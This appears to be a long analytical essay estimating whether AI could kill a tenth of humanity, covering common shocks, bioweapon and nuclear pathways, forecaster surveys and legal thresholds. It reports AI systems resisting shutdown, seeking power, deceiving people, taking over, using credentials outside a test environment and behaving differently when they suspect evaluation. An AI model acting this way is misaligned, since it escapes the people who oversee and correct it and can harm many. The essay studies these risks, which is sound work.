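Regions offer far more data than the world as a whole, but a regional rate does not translate directly into a world rate. For the world to lose a tenth of its population, or 830 million people, several large regions would in practice have to suffer terrible losses in the same few years. A disaster confined to India, the most populous country, would have to kill about 57% of its people to reach that total.

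Suppose the world has ten equal regions, and that each has a 2% chance of losing a third of its people in any five-year window. The world loses a tenth if at least three regions are hit in the same window. If the regions are independent, the chance is

$$\sum_{k=3}^{10} \binom{10}{k}\, 0.02^k\, 0.98^{10-k} \approx 0.09\%,$$

or once in about 5,800 years.

Now suppose that some of the risk comes from a common shock that hits all ten regions together, while each region's total risk stays at 2%.

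| Part of each region's risk from the common shock | Chance that the world loses a tenth in five years | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.09% | 5,800 years |
| A tenth | 0.26% | 1,900 years |
| Half | 1.0% | 500 years |
| All | 2.0% | 250 years |

The world rate varies by a factor of 23 across the rows, although in every row each region loses a third of its people about once in 250 years. As with a country and its districts, the world rate depends on how often one cause strikes many places at once.

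Trade made the Black Death a common shock. Izdebski and colleagues describe how an embargo had stopped Italian merchants from buying grain around the Black Sea. After bad harvests in Italy, the trade resumed in 1347, and by early 1348 Venetian merchants had filled many Italian granaries. The ships also brought plague, which spread inland from the main grain ports. It hardly spread in north-western Italy, which didn't depend on grain from overseas.

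Weather can also harm distant regions at the same time. Steinhardt's list includes the famines of 1876–79 in India, China, Brazil and North Africa as one event with 17 million deaths. An unusually strong El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific Ocean, helped cause drought in all four. The famines killed only 1.2% of humanity.

Cirillo and Taleb note that a war in ancient Italy could affect Gaul but not Australia, whereas a conflict in the Middle East could now start a world war. The global connections that let wars spread also carry vaccines, food aid and warnings, so a more connected world doesn't necessarily lose a tenth of its population more often.

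This also limits what we can infer about world risk from the recent decline in deadly regional losses. In the example with ten regions, halving each region's independent risk makes a world loss nearly eight times rarer if there is no common shock. But if all the risk comes from a common shock, local protection that leaves the shock unchanged does not change the world rate. Better harvests and the end of a civil war mostly reduce local risks, and do much less to reduce the risk from a new pandemic or a war between nuclear powers.

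## Could AI cause a loss this large?

AI could plausibly help to kill a tenth of humanity, but nobody has shown a complete route from existing systems to 830 million deaths. Median forecasts of the probability of an AI catastrophe that large by 2100 range from about 2% to 12%. AI is too new for us to tell from history which forecast is right, but an AI disaster would still have to kill people through disease, hunger or violence, and historical records show what each of those requires.

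Experts generally fear that people will use extremely powerful AI as a weapon or lose control of it, according to Axios. Either could lead to an engineered pandemic, a nuclear war or a failure of food and power supplies. If people lost control, AI systems might also attack them directly.

In 2025 a team at RAND studied whether AI could cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team started from the hypothesis that no one could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then looked for counterexamples involving nuclear weapons, pathogens and climate change. It considered only whether an AI could cause extinction, without assessing whether one would try. It concluded that doing so would be immensely difficult but not impossible. Losing a tenth of a population is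 a far lower threshold than extinction, and some of the obstacles the team found to extinction wouldn't prevent a loss of that size.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) breaks a catastrophe into steps. Something hazardous has to have real effects, the effects have to spread widely, and attempts to stop them have to fail. Extinction also requires that survivors can't recover. Each step needs its own evidence, so an AI system's high score on a biology exam is weak evidence about whether a disease would spread around the world. The paper gives no probability for the whole sequence.

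### An engineered pandemic

An engineered pandemic would resemble smallpox in Iceland or influenza in Samoa, except that people would have made the disease. AI would have to help someone do laboratory work they couldn't otherwise do. The disease would then have to spread through most of the world and kill at least 10% to 20% of the people it infected. Vermeer's team considered a pandemic a plausible extinction threat, and thought the main obstacle to extinction was that some communities would isolate themselves. Isolation matters much less for a 10% loss, because a disease could kill a tenth of humanity without reaching billions of people.

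The best experiment on the first step found no clear effect from access to AI. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete a series of laboratory tasks that model part of the work of building a virus. Half could use only the internet, while the other half could also use large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group.

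Those percentages correspond to about four and five people. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Even if twice as many people had finished with AI as without it, the difference wouldn't have been statistically significant. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the trial team's summary, adds that the AI group did better on 16 of 17 steps. This is weaker evidence than it looks because the same people attempted all the steps, so the results aren't independent.

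AI helps novices much more when the work is on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those without it. The novices with AI also beat experts who had only the internet on three of four tests. About 90% said they had little difficulty getting potentially dangerous information despite the models' safeguards. The two studies' results probably differ because laboratory work depends so much on practice. Neither study tested how much AI helps trained biologists, who would need less help.

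The models in the laboratory trial are also more than a year old. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the AI company Anthropic treated the model as having reached the company's risk threshold for known chemical and biological weapons. In November, Anthropic judged that the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold for novel weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed, but doubted that such tests would predict a sudden jump in ability.

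Williams reports that in the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 0.8% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill a tenth of humanity by 2100, and the median biological-risk expert gave 3%. These figures include pathogens that people might make without AI.

### A nuclear war and the famine after it

Of the ways AI could kill a tenth of humanity, nuclear war has the most evidence that the event itself would cause that many deaths. Vermeer's team thinks humanity would probably survive even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or more warheads, but a war could kill a tenth of people without causing extinction. In 2022 the climate scientist Lili Xia and colleagues estimated that hunger could kill more than two billion people after a large war between India and Pakistan, and more than five billion after one between the United States and Russia. The estimates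 depend on smoke from burning cities blocking sunlight for years, and critics dispute how much smoke would rise high enough to do so. Like the droughts of the 1870s, the loss of sunlight would damage harvests on several continents at once.

AI's contribution is less certain. It would matter only if it made such a war considerably more likely, for example by producing a false warning, leaving leaders less time to decide, or leading one side to believe it could destroy the other's weapons in a first strike.

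Rose Hadshar's summary of the tournament's AI forecasts, written with its organisers, reports that some participants feared overconfident armed forces would adopt AI without understanding it. Others thought AI might make a first strike harder, or barely affect nuclear deterrence. The median superforecaster put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 at 4%, almost twice the figure for AI.

The forecasting group Samotsvety (2024) put the chance of a third world war within ten years at 15%, with individual estimates from 10% to 40%. But one of its forecasters used 10 million deaths as the cutoff for a world war, which is far below the threshold.

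### Failure of food, power or health systems

A long failure of essential services could kill people the way a siege does, or the way the collapse of care did in Iceland. In 2015 Russian military hackers cut off electricity to more than 200,000 people in Ukraine, but only for several hours. To kill a tenth of humanity, a failure would have to last for many months in many countries. If people in half the world were dying at the rate the IPC uses to define famine, and nobody else died, losing a tenth of humanity would take nearly three years.

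AI could help attackers cause such a failure, or make one more likely by accident. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that essential institutions that rely on the same models may fail together. A faulty model could then be a common shock, the kind of event that matters most for the world rate. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, draws on the theory of "normal accidents", in which small faults in complex, tightly connected systems can combine into a disaster even if each part seems to work as intended.

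However, engineers can repair equipment, governments can ration food, and countries don't all run the same systems. No power cut or computer failure on record has come close to killing a tenth of a country's population.

Smaller disasters are much easier to imagine. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a survey of its expert panel, superforecasters and the public in May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050. Superforecasters gave 70% and the public 35%. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. However, a loss of 830 million people would be nearly 17 million times the survey's threshold of 50 deaths.

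### AI systems that act against people

The closest historical parallel to an AI attack is deliberate killing by a state or army that controls weapons, food or movement. An AI system wouldn't need to hate people to attack them. Sienicki and Sienicki explain that a system might seek resources or resist shutdown to help it achieve some other goal, though not every capable system would.

Vermeer's team identified four things an AI would need to do to wipe out humanity. It would have to adopt extinction as an objective, gain control of the necessary physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding its plans, and keep running without people to maintain it. To kill a tenth of the population, an AI would still need to control dangerous systems, and probably to deceive people. But it wouldn't need to aim for extinction, or to keep running without people, because most people would still be alive.

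The philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated the risk of a harmful attempt to gain power by multiplying the probabilities of four steps. In his estimate, which Hadshar cites, there is a 65% chance that people will be able to build capable, planning AI systems by 2070, and an 80% chance that they will have strong incentives to do so. There is then a 40% chance that safe versions will be much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive, and a 65% chance that some unsafe systems will seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage:

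$$0.65 \times 0.80 \times 0.40 \times 0.65 \approx 14\%$$

Raising each step by ten percentage points gives 25%, and lowering each by ten gives 6%. A trillion dollars of damage could also cause few deaths, so the 14% is not an estimate for the threshold.

Evidence from current models is mixed. Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Claude Mythos 5.2 as low. Help Net Security reports that, in a deliberately weakened test environment, the model used files or credentials from outside the environment in 3.1% of scenarios, down from 39% for Mythos 5. But in 96% of cases in a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, good results are weaker evidence of how it will behave in real use.

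### Does AI resemble past killers?

In *Analyzing the historical rate of catastrophes*, Steinhardt compares AI with the causes of past disasters, including the extinction of other species. Most of those causes were large natural events, organisms to which their victims weren't adapted, or coordinated groups of people. A cause had to be large from the start or have some way of spreading.

AI has several of these traits. It can copy itself, as a pathogen can, and adapt quickly to new data. Developers could probably also train AI systems to coordinate in larger groups than people can. Steinhardt says humans evolved for groups of about 150. A system that could both plan and copy itself would be unlike anything in the record, including viruses, which can't plan, and armies, which can't copy themselves. AI could also cause unemployment and political unrest, or help people make other dangerous technologies.

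Steinhardt therefore adds 10% for AI to his historical estimate of a 5% chance of losing a tenth of humanity over 25 years. The traits are a reason to expect some increase, but he leaves the justification for 10% to a later post.

Steinhardt also raises the main counterargument, that no earlier technology caused such a loss by itself. Many inventions have changed how people live and fight, so the fact that AI is a powerful new technology isn't enough to put its risk far above the historical rate. AI might even prevent deaths by improving harvests or making people richer. Steinhardt answers that other technologies could also bring such benefits, but almost none of them copy themselves, adapt and coordinate.

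AI's dependence on people weakens the comparison with extinct species, but this matters less when the loss is a tenth of the population rather than all of it. Predators rarely wipe out their prey, because they starve when prey becomes scarce unless they can eat something else. Similarly, AI currently depends on people to run power stations and make computer chips, so a system that killed everyone would soon stop working. This kind of dependence doesn't rule out a large loss short of extinction, since smallpox also depends on living people and it killed a quarter of Icelanders.

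### What forecasters expect

In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years at 0.01% by 2030, 0.73% by 2050 and 2.13% by 2100. The median AI expert gave 0.35%, 5% and 12%. The superforecasters' figures come from 88 people and the experts' from only 30.

The participants who best predicted other people's forecasts were less worried. Their median forecast was 1.82% by 2100 among the top fifth of superforecasters and 3% among the top fifth of AI experts, a group of only five people. Karger and colleagues also found that people strongly concerned about AI overestimated how worried others were. But Hadshar notes that superforecasters may predict one another well because they belong to a small social group, rather than because they understand the future better.

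The wording of a question can also change the answers. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public about extinction, their estimates were about a million times lower if they answered in odds instead of percentages. The effect was probably smaller for tournament participants, who were more used to thinking about probabilities, but nobody has measured it for them.

The 2026 panel used almost the same threshold, but its experts gave separate answers for slow and rapid AI progress. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks by 2030. The experts' median estimates of the chance of an AI-related catastrophe were 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100 with slow progress, and 1%, 5% and 10% by the same years with rapid progress. By late 2026, AI was already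 doing more than assisting people in mathematics and software, so the slow scenario looks increasingly unlikely.

Some panellists thought smaller disasters would lead governments to act before anything killed a tenth of humanity. Optimists and pessimists agreed that rapid progress would leave society less time to adapt.

With rapid progress, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15%, and attributed about two-thirds of that risk to AI. With slow progress, AI's share was roughly 30%. These shares depend on what counts as an AI catastrophe. Some panellists thought AI would become involved in almost every disaster, while others treated wars and pandemics as largely separate risks. For example, a nuclear war that began with an AI system's false warning could reasonably count as an AI catastrophe or as a separate risk.

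Around October 2024, Tamay's *Ragnarök Question Series* on Metaculus gave a 30% chance that the world's population will fall by a tenth within a five-year period by 2100. It also gave a 37% chance that, if a global catastrophe happens, AI will have caused it. Multiplying the two gives about an 11% chance of an AI-caused loss this large, but different people answered the two questions, so this isn't a real forecast.

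On another of the site's questions, 226 forecasters gave a 68% chance that an AI catastrophe, if one occurred, would kill at least 95% of humanity. In the tournament, the superforecasters' median for extinction from AI was 18% of their median for AI catastrophe, compared with about 2% for nuclear war. Forecasters therefore think an AI disaster that kills a tenth of humanity is unusually likely to kill far more.

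| Forecast of an AI catastrophe | Probability | Period | Average yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | 2.13% | to 2100 | 0.03% |
| Tournament AI experts, 2022 | 12% | to 2100 | 0.16% |
| Steinhardt, 2023 | 10% | 25 years | 0.42% |
| Metaculus, two questions multiplied, about 2024 | 11% | to 2100 | 0.15% |
| Panel experts, slow progress, 2026 | 2% | to 2100 | 0.03% |
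| Panel experts, rapid progress, 2026 | 10% | to 2100 | 0.14% |

Some well-known warnings from 2026 concern outcomes other than large population losses. Forbes Australia reported that Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto in November that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He was warning about a loss of control to AI, and a takeover might kill few people.

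Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10% but judged current models low-risk, according to a September newsletter from the Center for AI Safety. Extinction would almost certainly involve losing a tenth of the population within five years, so his figure implies a yearly rate of more than 1% for a loss that large, at least seven times the panel's rate with rapid progress.

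### How the 2022 forecasters have done so far

The tournament's forecasters underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews 38 questions with known answers. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%. Across that question and three AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

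This doesn't show that the experts are right about catastrophe. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both expected more progress in green technology than happened. People who did well on the short-run questions were about as worried about long-run risks as people who did badly. Correctly predicting that AI will soon solve hard mathematics problems also doesn't show that someone can predict whether it will kill anyone.

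Still, the errors are a reason to raise the superforecasters' 2.13%. Hadshar reports that in a survey after the tournament, their median forecast for extinction from AI by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% when they assumed that AI could fully replace human labour by 2070. If their forecast for a catastrophe rose by the same factor, it would be about 9%, close to the 2026 panel's forecast of 10% under rapid progress. This comparison is rough because the survey asked about extinction, and the risk of most survivable disasters might not rise by the same factor.

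### Should a historical rate limit these numbers?

Accurate forecasters usually start with how often similar events have happened and then adjust. Steinhardt argues that this guards against trusting vivid stories, which tend to be too specific to be likely. It is hard to decide, though, which events are similar to the arrival of very capable AI.

*AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) uses several comparisons for AI that surpasses human abilities to estimate the chance of human extinction by 2070. The estimates range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. Comparisons with known dangers such as asteroids gave very low estimates. Comparing AI's effect on humans with humans' effect on other species gave some of the highest, because many large animals died out soon after people arrived. Critics call this method "reference-class tennis", in which each side answers the other's comparison with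 one of its own. Freitas-Groff replies that some comparisons are more plausible than others, and that the exercise at least shows which ones a high or low estimate depends on.

Past inventions are perhaps the most natural comparison, and they show how much room the record leaves. Suppose people have made $n$ threatening inventions and none has caused a catastrophe. With the neutral starting assumption Freitas-Groff uses, the estimated chance that the next one will is

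$$\frac{0.5}{n+1}.$$

The estimate is about 6% for seven inventions and 0.6% for 80. Freitas-Groff applies the method to extinction, but it works equally well for the loss of a tenth of the population, since no past invention has killed that many people by itself. That record supports a low estimate, but it can't rule out a risk of several per cent. The estimate depends on how many inventions count as threatening, which is a matter of judgement.

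The historical rate of roughly 0.1% a year is more useful as a check. Over the 74 years to 2100, it gives about a 7% chance of losing a tenth of humanity from any cause. If we treat the 2026 panel's medians for rapid progress as one person's forecast, removing AI's 10% from the 15% total leaves between 5% and 6% for everything else, which is close to the historical figure. The panel's experts therefore seem to expect other causes to continue at about the historical rate, and to add a somewhat larger risk from AI.

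That addition is large but consistent with the record. Hubinger's estimate, however, implies that AI adds 1% a year, which is ten times the historical rate from all causes and needs specific evidence about AI.

The lack of a catastrophe since ChatGPT's release in late 2022 doesn't settle the question either. Even if AI had added Steinhardt's 0.42% a year to the risk throughout, the chance of four years without a catastrophe would have been 98%.

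## Which AI harms would the measure miss?

A threshold of a tenth of the world's population dying within five years would miss every AI harm on record, and it could also miss some of the worst harms people fear. It requires 830 million deaths, millions of times the number anyone has so far linked to chatbots. AI could help a dictatorship last indefinitely, or take the most important decisions away from humans, without killing many people.

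### Recorded deaths

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) reports that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm, has more than 1,000 entries. Stanford University's AI Index counted 233 new incidents in 2024, up from about 150 the year before. Part of the growth comes from wider use of AI and more reporting. The total is also a poor guide to deaths, because entries range from fatal crashes to biased hiring tools.

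By the end of 2025, lawsuits and news reports had linked chatbots to about 15 deaths, most of them suicides. In one case, the parents of a 16-year-old in California sued OpenAI, arguing that ChatGPT had encouraged their son's suicidal thoughts. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help and that he had got around its safeguards. In January 2026 the chatbot company Character.AI agreed to settle a similar case over the death of a 14-year-old in Florida, so no court ruled on whether its product caused the death.

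It is hard to separate deaths that chatbots cause from the deaths of people who happened to use one. About 9 in every 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. If a billion people use chatbots, about 90,000 of them would die by suicide each year even if chatbots had no effect on suicide. Some of the known deaths might therefore have happened anyway. Other deaths that a chatbot contributed to may never reach a court or a newspaper.

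Crash investigators have better evidence, but they often find several causes. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman crossing a road in Arizona. Its sensors detected her more than five seconds before impact, but the software didn't recognise her as a pedestrian, and the safety driver was looking at a phone. US investigators named the driver's inattention as the probable cause and also criticised Uber's safety practices. In 2024 the US road safety regulator reported at least 13 fatal crashes in which drivers had apparently misused Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and brakes but needs an attentive driver. A Florida jury later assigned a third of the blame for one fatal Autopilot crash to Tesla and two-thirds to the driver.

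Military targeting may account for far more deaths, but nobody outside the armed forces can count them. In 2024 the magazine *+972* reported that an Israeli system called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants, and that officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike. The Israeli army said the system was only a database for cross-checking intelligence. Even if the magazine is right, officers chose to attack and decided how many civilian deaths to accept, so many of the victims might have died even without AI.

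Setting an upper limit doesn't require sorting these cases. Apart from the first row, the table counts every death of a given kind, whether or not AI was involved.

| Deaths | Number | Share of the world's population | How many times larger the threshold is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linked to chatbots by the end of 2025 | about 15 | 0.0000002% | 55 million |
| All violent deaths in Gaza, first two years of the war | 115,000 | 0.0014% | 7,200 |
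| All suicides worldwide over five years | 3.6 million | 0.04% | 230 |
| All road deaths worldwide over five years | 6 million | 0.07% | 140 |

Even if AI had caused all of these deaths, they would add up to about 0.1% of humanity.

### Large harms that need not kill

Grey and Segerie also use 10% of the world's population to define a catastrophe, but they count the people affected, not the people killed. The 1918 influenza killed at most about 5% of humanity but infected perhaps a third, so it meets their threshold but not the forecasters'. Mass unemployment or AI-driven surveillance could meet Grey and Segerie's threshold without killing anyone.

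The largest harm of this kind is permanent disempowerment. Sienicki and Sienicki define it as the permanent loss of people's meaningful influence over the long-term course of civilisation, with no realistic way to get it back. People might still be alive and even prosperous. It could begin with a sudden AI takeover that killed few people, or with people gradually handing important decisions to AI systems. The loss becomes permanent only if people can no longer overrule the systems, replace them or change the rules.

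*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) explains how this could happen gradually, without any AI system deceiving or attacking anyone. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. This dependence gives ordinary people influence, even where they have few formal rights. If AI does most of the work, companies and governments can more easily ignore people. The changes could also reinforce one another, for example if companies that no longer need workers use their wealth to influence laws.

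The weak point of this argument is that people would have time to react. Voters could tax AI companies or reserve some decisions for humans while they still had the power to do so. Kulveit and colleagues reply that any company or country that held back would lose out to its competitors. How serious the danger is therefore depends on whether governments can agree on limits, and a count of deaths would give no warning whether they can or not.

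A measure based on survival can mislead, as one forecasting study shows. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports on 11 people who were very concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, whom the Forecasting Research Institute brought together in 2023 as a follow-up to its tournament. One concerned participant lowered their estimate of existential catastrophe from 65% to 55% because they put more weight on futures in which AI takes over and people don't soon die out, not because they had become more hopeful about keeping control of AI.

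People also disagree about whether losing control would be bad. Participants in the study estimated when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, dominating people at least as much as people dominated other animals in 2023. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450, although three of the 11 sceptics said it would never happen. Some participants did not think this change would necessarily be bad.

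A lasting dictatorship is easier to recognise as a harm. Past dictators depended on soldiers, police and officials, who could refuse orders or join a revolt. AI could do much of their work, and it could watch a whole population more cheaply than any earlier secret police could. Past dictatorships often killed many people, but one that could detect every plot early might need to kill fewer, so the measure could miss it.

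Mass unemployment might not raise death rates. In the United States, about a quarter of the workforce had no job in 1933, yet life expectancy was several years higher than in 1929. Suicides rose, but deaths from most other major causes fell. A modern collapse in employment could be worse if it were permanent, or if governments that relied on taxing wages could no longer pay for health care and pensions.

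A count of human deaths also leaves out harm to other beings. Grey and Segerie discuss the possibility that future civilisations will create huge numbers of artificial minds that can suffer. Nobody knows whether such minds are possible, but if they are, they could suffer while the human population kept growing.

### Deaths that are too few or too slow

A disaster that killed 100 million people, or 1.2% of the world's population, would fall far short of the threshold. That death toll is higher than any estimate for the Second World War in the historical lists. It would meet the 1% threshold in the 2022 tournament's pathogen questions, such as the one about genetically engineered pathogens that *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) quotes. AI laws and company policies generally use much lower thresholds still.

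Rosenberg and colleagues also asked about smaller AI disasters, including whether an AI system would, by 2030, cause more than 10,000 deaths or more than $10 billion of damage within three days. Because the question includes damage, a cyberattack can count even if it kills nobody. But the three-day limit excludes most epidemics and would exclude deaths linked to chatbots, however many there were.

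A slow loss can be as large as the threshold and still fail the test. If AI caused 830 million extra deaths spread evenly over 30 years, the number in any five years would be

$$\frac{830}{30} \times 5 \approx 138 \text{ million},$$

or 1.7% of the population. The world's crude death rate would rise from about 7.5 to 10.8 per 1,000, which is close to the current rate in Italy, a healthy country with many old people.

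An AI disaster might not be fast. One sceptic, whom Rosenberg and colleagues call Blake, argued that a hostile AI that could exist indefinitely would have no reason to hurry, and might slowly sterilise people instead of killing them. The moderator answered that an AI that wanted as many resources as possible would lose some by waiting, because the universe is expanding. Humans might also build a rival AI in the meantime. Both arguments rely on guesses about the goals of a system that doesn't exist, so they give little reason to assume that five years is the right period.

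Blake's example also shows a larger gap. If people could no longer have children, humanity would die out in a little over a century, but nobody would have to die earlier than usual. A threshold that counts only deaths caused by an event would miss this extinction. A measure of net population decline would eventually detect it, as the remaining people grew old and died. In single countries, however, emigration can cause a net decline and raise a false alarm.

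### Who decides that AI was the cause?

If a tenth of humanity died in a war or an epidemic, the death toll alone would not show whether AI was responsible. The rules for deciding this differ widely between forecasting questions.

Rosenberg and colleagues use a broad rule, under which AI counts as the cause if more than 80% of a panel believe that the catastrophe would not have happened without advances in AI after 2022. The panel consists of researchers at the organisation that funded the study, half of them working on global health and half on long-run risks to humanity. Choosing the panel in advance makes it harder to pick judges who favour one answer. But the panellists must have worked there in 2023, and most of them will be dead by 2100, the last year the question covers.

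A question on Manifold Markets, *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause at least 1 million deaths*, uses a much narrower rule. It excludes deaths from human decisions in which AI was only a tool, such as in war. The AI's actions must also be something its operators couldn't reasonably have predicted. This would exclude a disaster caused by a company that released a dangerous system despite warnings from its own staff, which is one of the more realistic ways for a disaster to happen.

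| If this killed a tenth of humanity | Would the 2023 study blame AI? | Would the Manifold question? |
|---|---|---|
| A terrorist uses AI to design a virus | Yes, if the terrorist needed the AI | No |
| A leader starts a nuclear war after a false warning from an AI system | Probably | Probably not |
| An AI system attacks people, and its operators had ignored the risk | Yes | No |
| An AI system attacks people without any warning signs | Yes | Yes |

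Traders on the Manifold market put the chance of at least a million such deaths before 2100 at 78%, despite the market's narrow rule. The market is small and uses play money, so the figure is worth little as a forecast.

Under the broad rule, nearly everything can count as caused by AI. Blake was asked how likely AI was to cause the deaths of at least 60% of humanity within a five-year period. Blake thought AI would be so widespread by 2100 that almost any disaster on that scale, short of an asteroid impact, would involve it. Blake therefore gave a probability of 1.5%, higher than Blake's forecasts for extinction would have suggested.

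The same rule can also miss a real effect. Suppose the yearly chance of a nuclear war is 1% without AI and 1.5% with it, because AI adds new ways for a war to start. If a war happens, the chance that AI made the difference is

$$\frac{1.5 - 1.0}{1.5} \approx 33\%.$$

The measure could miss a war that AI made more likely. Suppose AI raised the yearly chance of a war that would kill a billion people by half a percentage point, less than doubling it. AI would then add an average of 5 million deaths a year. But if the war happened and the panel couldn't trace how it began, its members should conclude that it would probably have happened anyway, and AI would not count as the cause. With no other evidence, they should blame AI only if it had more than doubled the risk.

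A group of trusted people could decide each case instead of applying rigid rules. *long list of ai questions*, a collection of possible forecasting questions, proposes a "resolution council" to make such subjective judgements. A council could weigh evidence that nobody had foreseen when writing the question, but forecasters would have to predict the council's opinion as well as the event. Asking about deaths from any cause, with and without rapid AI progress, avoids much of this problem because nobody has to assign blame afterwards.

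### How a broader definition changed the forecasts

Rosenberg and colleagues used two definitions of disaster, and their concerned and sceptical groups disagreed much less on the broader one. For the main question, an existential catastrophe meant extinction or an unrecoverable collapse, in which either yearly world output stayed below $1 trillion or the population stayed below 1 million for at least a million years. Even the output criterion mostly measures death, since one sceptic worked out that output that low would probably mean at least 85% of people had died. The concerned group's final median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, about 170 times the sceptics' 0.12%.

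At a participant's suggestion, the organisers also asked about a wider set of outcomes caused by AI: extinction, a fall in population to below half its 2023 level, and very low well-being. Very low well-being meant a score below 4 out of 10 for the middle-ranked country in the World Happiness Report, which ranks countries by how people rate their own lives. In 2020–22 that country was Bolivia, with 5.7, and only about ten countries scored below 4.

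| When one of these outcomes first happens | Concerned group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not within 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

Each figure is a separate median, so the columns don't add up to exactly 100%. The last row implies that the concerned group put the chance of a very bad outcome over the thousand years at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%.

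Neither group persuaded the other during the eight-week project. The concerned group's median estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Their answers to the broader question were closer because it covered more outcomes and a much longer period. At the historical rate of 0.1% a year, the chance of losing a tenth of humanity at least once in a thousand years is 63%.

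The two groups also worried about different outcomes. The sceptics' median probabilities for the separate outcomes by 2100 add up to about 7.6%, of which 6.5 percentage points are for very low well-being and less than 0.1 for extinction. The concerned group's add up to 23.5%, of which 15.5 points are for extinction and 3 for very low well-being. Adding medians gives only a rough total, and the concerned group's own figure for all the outcomes together was 35%. Still, most of what the sceptics feared before 2100 was very low well-being, which a threshold based on deaths could miss.

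The sceptics gave a higher probability than the concerned group to one of these outcomes. Their median probability that people would use AI to make life very bad by 2100, for example through a global surveillance state, was 4%, compared with the concerned group's 2%.

### The case for counting deaths

The best reason to count deaths is that the alternatives are hard to define. Josh Rosenberg explains in *All of Jhrosenberg's Comments + Replies* that the organisers first wanted a definition closer to the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, but after several interviews with experts they still had no satisfactory way to decide whether that, or an "unrecoverable dystopia", had happened. In the same discussion, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt suggested that a definition of AI takeover should exclude systems that people had deliberately chosen as their successors, unless those systems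 turned out to have the wrong goals. Applying that definition would require someone to judge what those people would have wanted.

Separate teams can check a death toll against censuses, death registers and surveys. Their estimates for a modern catastrophe might differ by 100 million or more, but the records would show whether the toll was closer to 80 million or 800 million. No such records could confirm that a collapse will last a million years.

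A death toll also allows comparisons between causes. The tournament's superforecasters rated a nuclear catastrophe almost twice as likely as an AI one, and the two estimates can be compared because both questions used the same threshold. A single index of deaths, freedom and well-being would need weights, such as how many years of dictatorship are as bad as one death, and forecasters who agreed about the future could still disagree about the weights.

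Forecasters can instead ask separate questions, as the 2023 survey did. Some other harms are already measurable. The V-Dem Institute in Sweden, for example, estimates that 72% of the world's people lived in autocracies in 2024. But a yearly count can't show whether any of those governments will last forever, and by the time that became clear, it would be too late to act on a forecast.

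## What thresholds do AI laws and companies use instead?

AI laws and company policies use thresholds far lower than a tenth of humanity. California and New York define a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. OpenAI's main safety policy sets its threshold at thousands of deaths, while the European Union and Google DeepMind don't give a number. Low thresholds make sense for rules that have to work before anyone dies, but most of these thresholds specify only the size of the harm, not how likely it has to be.

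### State laws and the EU code

The State of California's SB 53 (2025) covers "frontier models", which are general-purpose AI models trained with more than $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations. The harm must be a "foreseeable and material risk", and the model must materially contribute to it by doing one of three things:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
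- carrying out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- escaping the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes lawful activity of the federal government and information that people could easily get without AI, so it is narrower than the tenth-in-five-years threshold in some ways. If the US military lawfully relied on an AI warning system and a false alarm started a nuclear war, the 830 million deaths might fall outside SB 53. So might a famine that began when officials followed bad advice from an AI model. A forecaster would count both as catastrophes.

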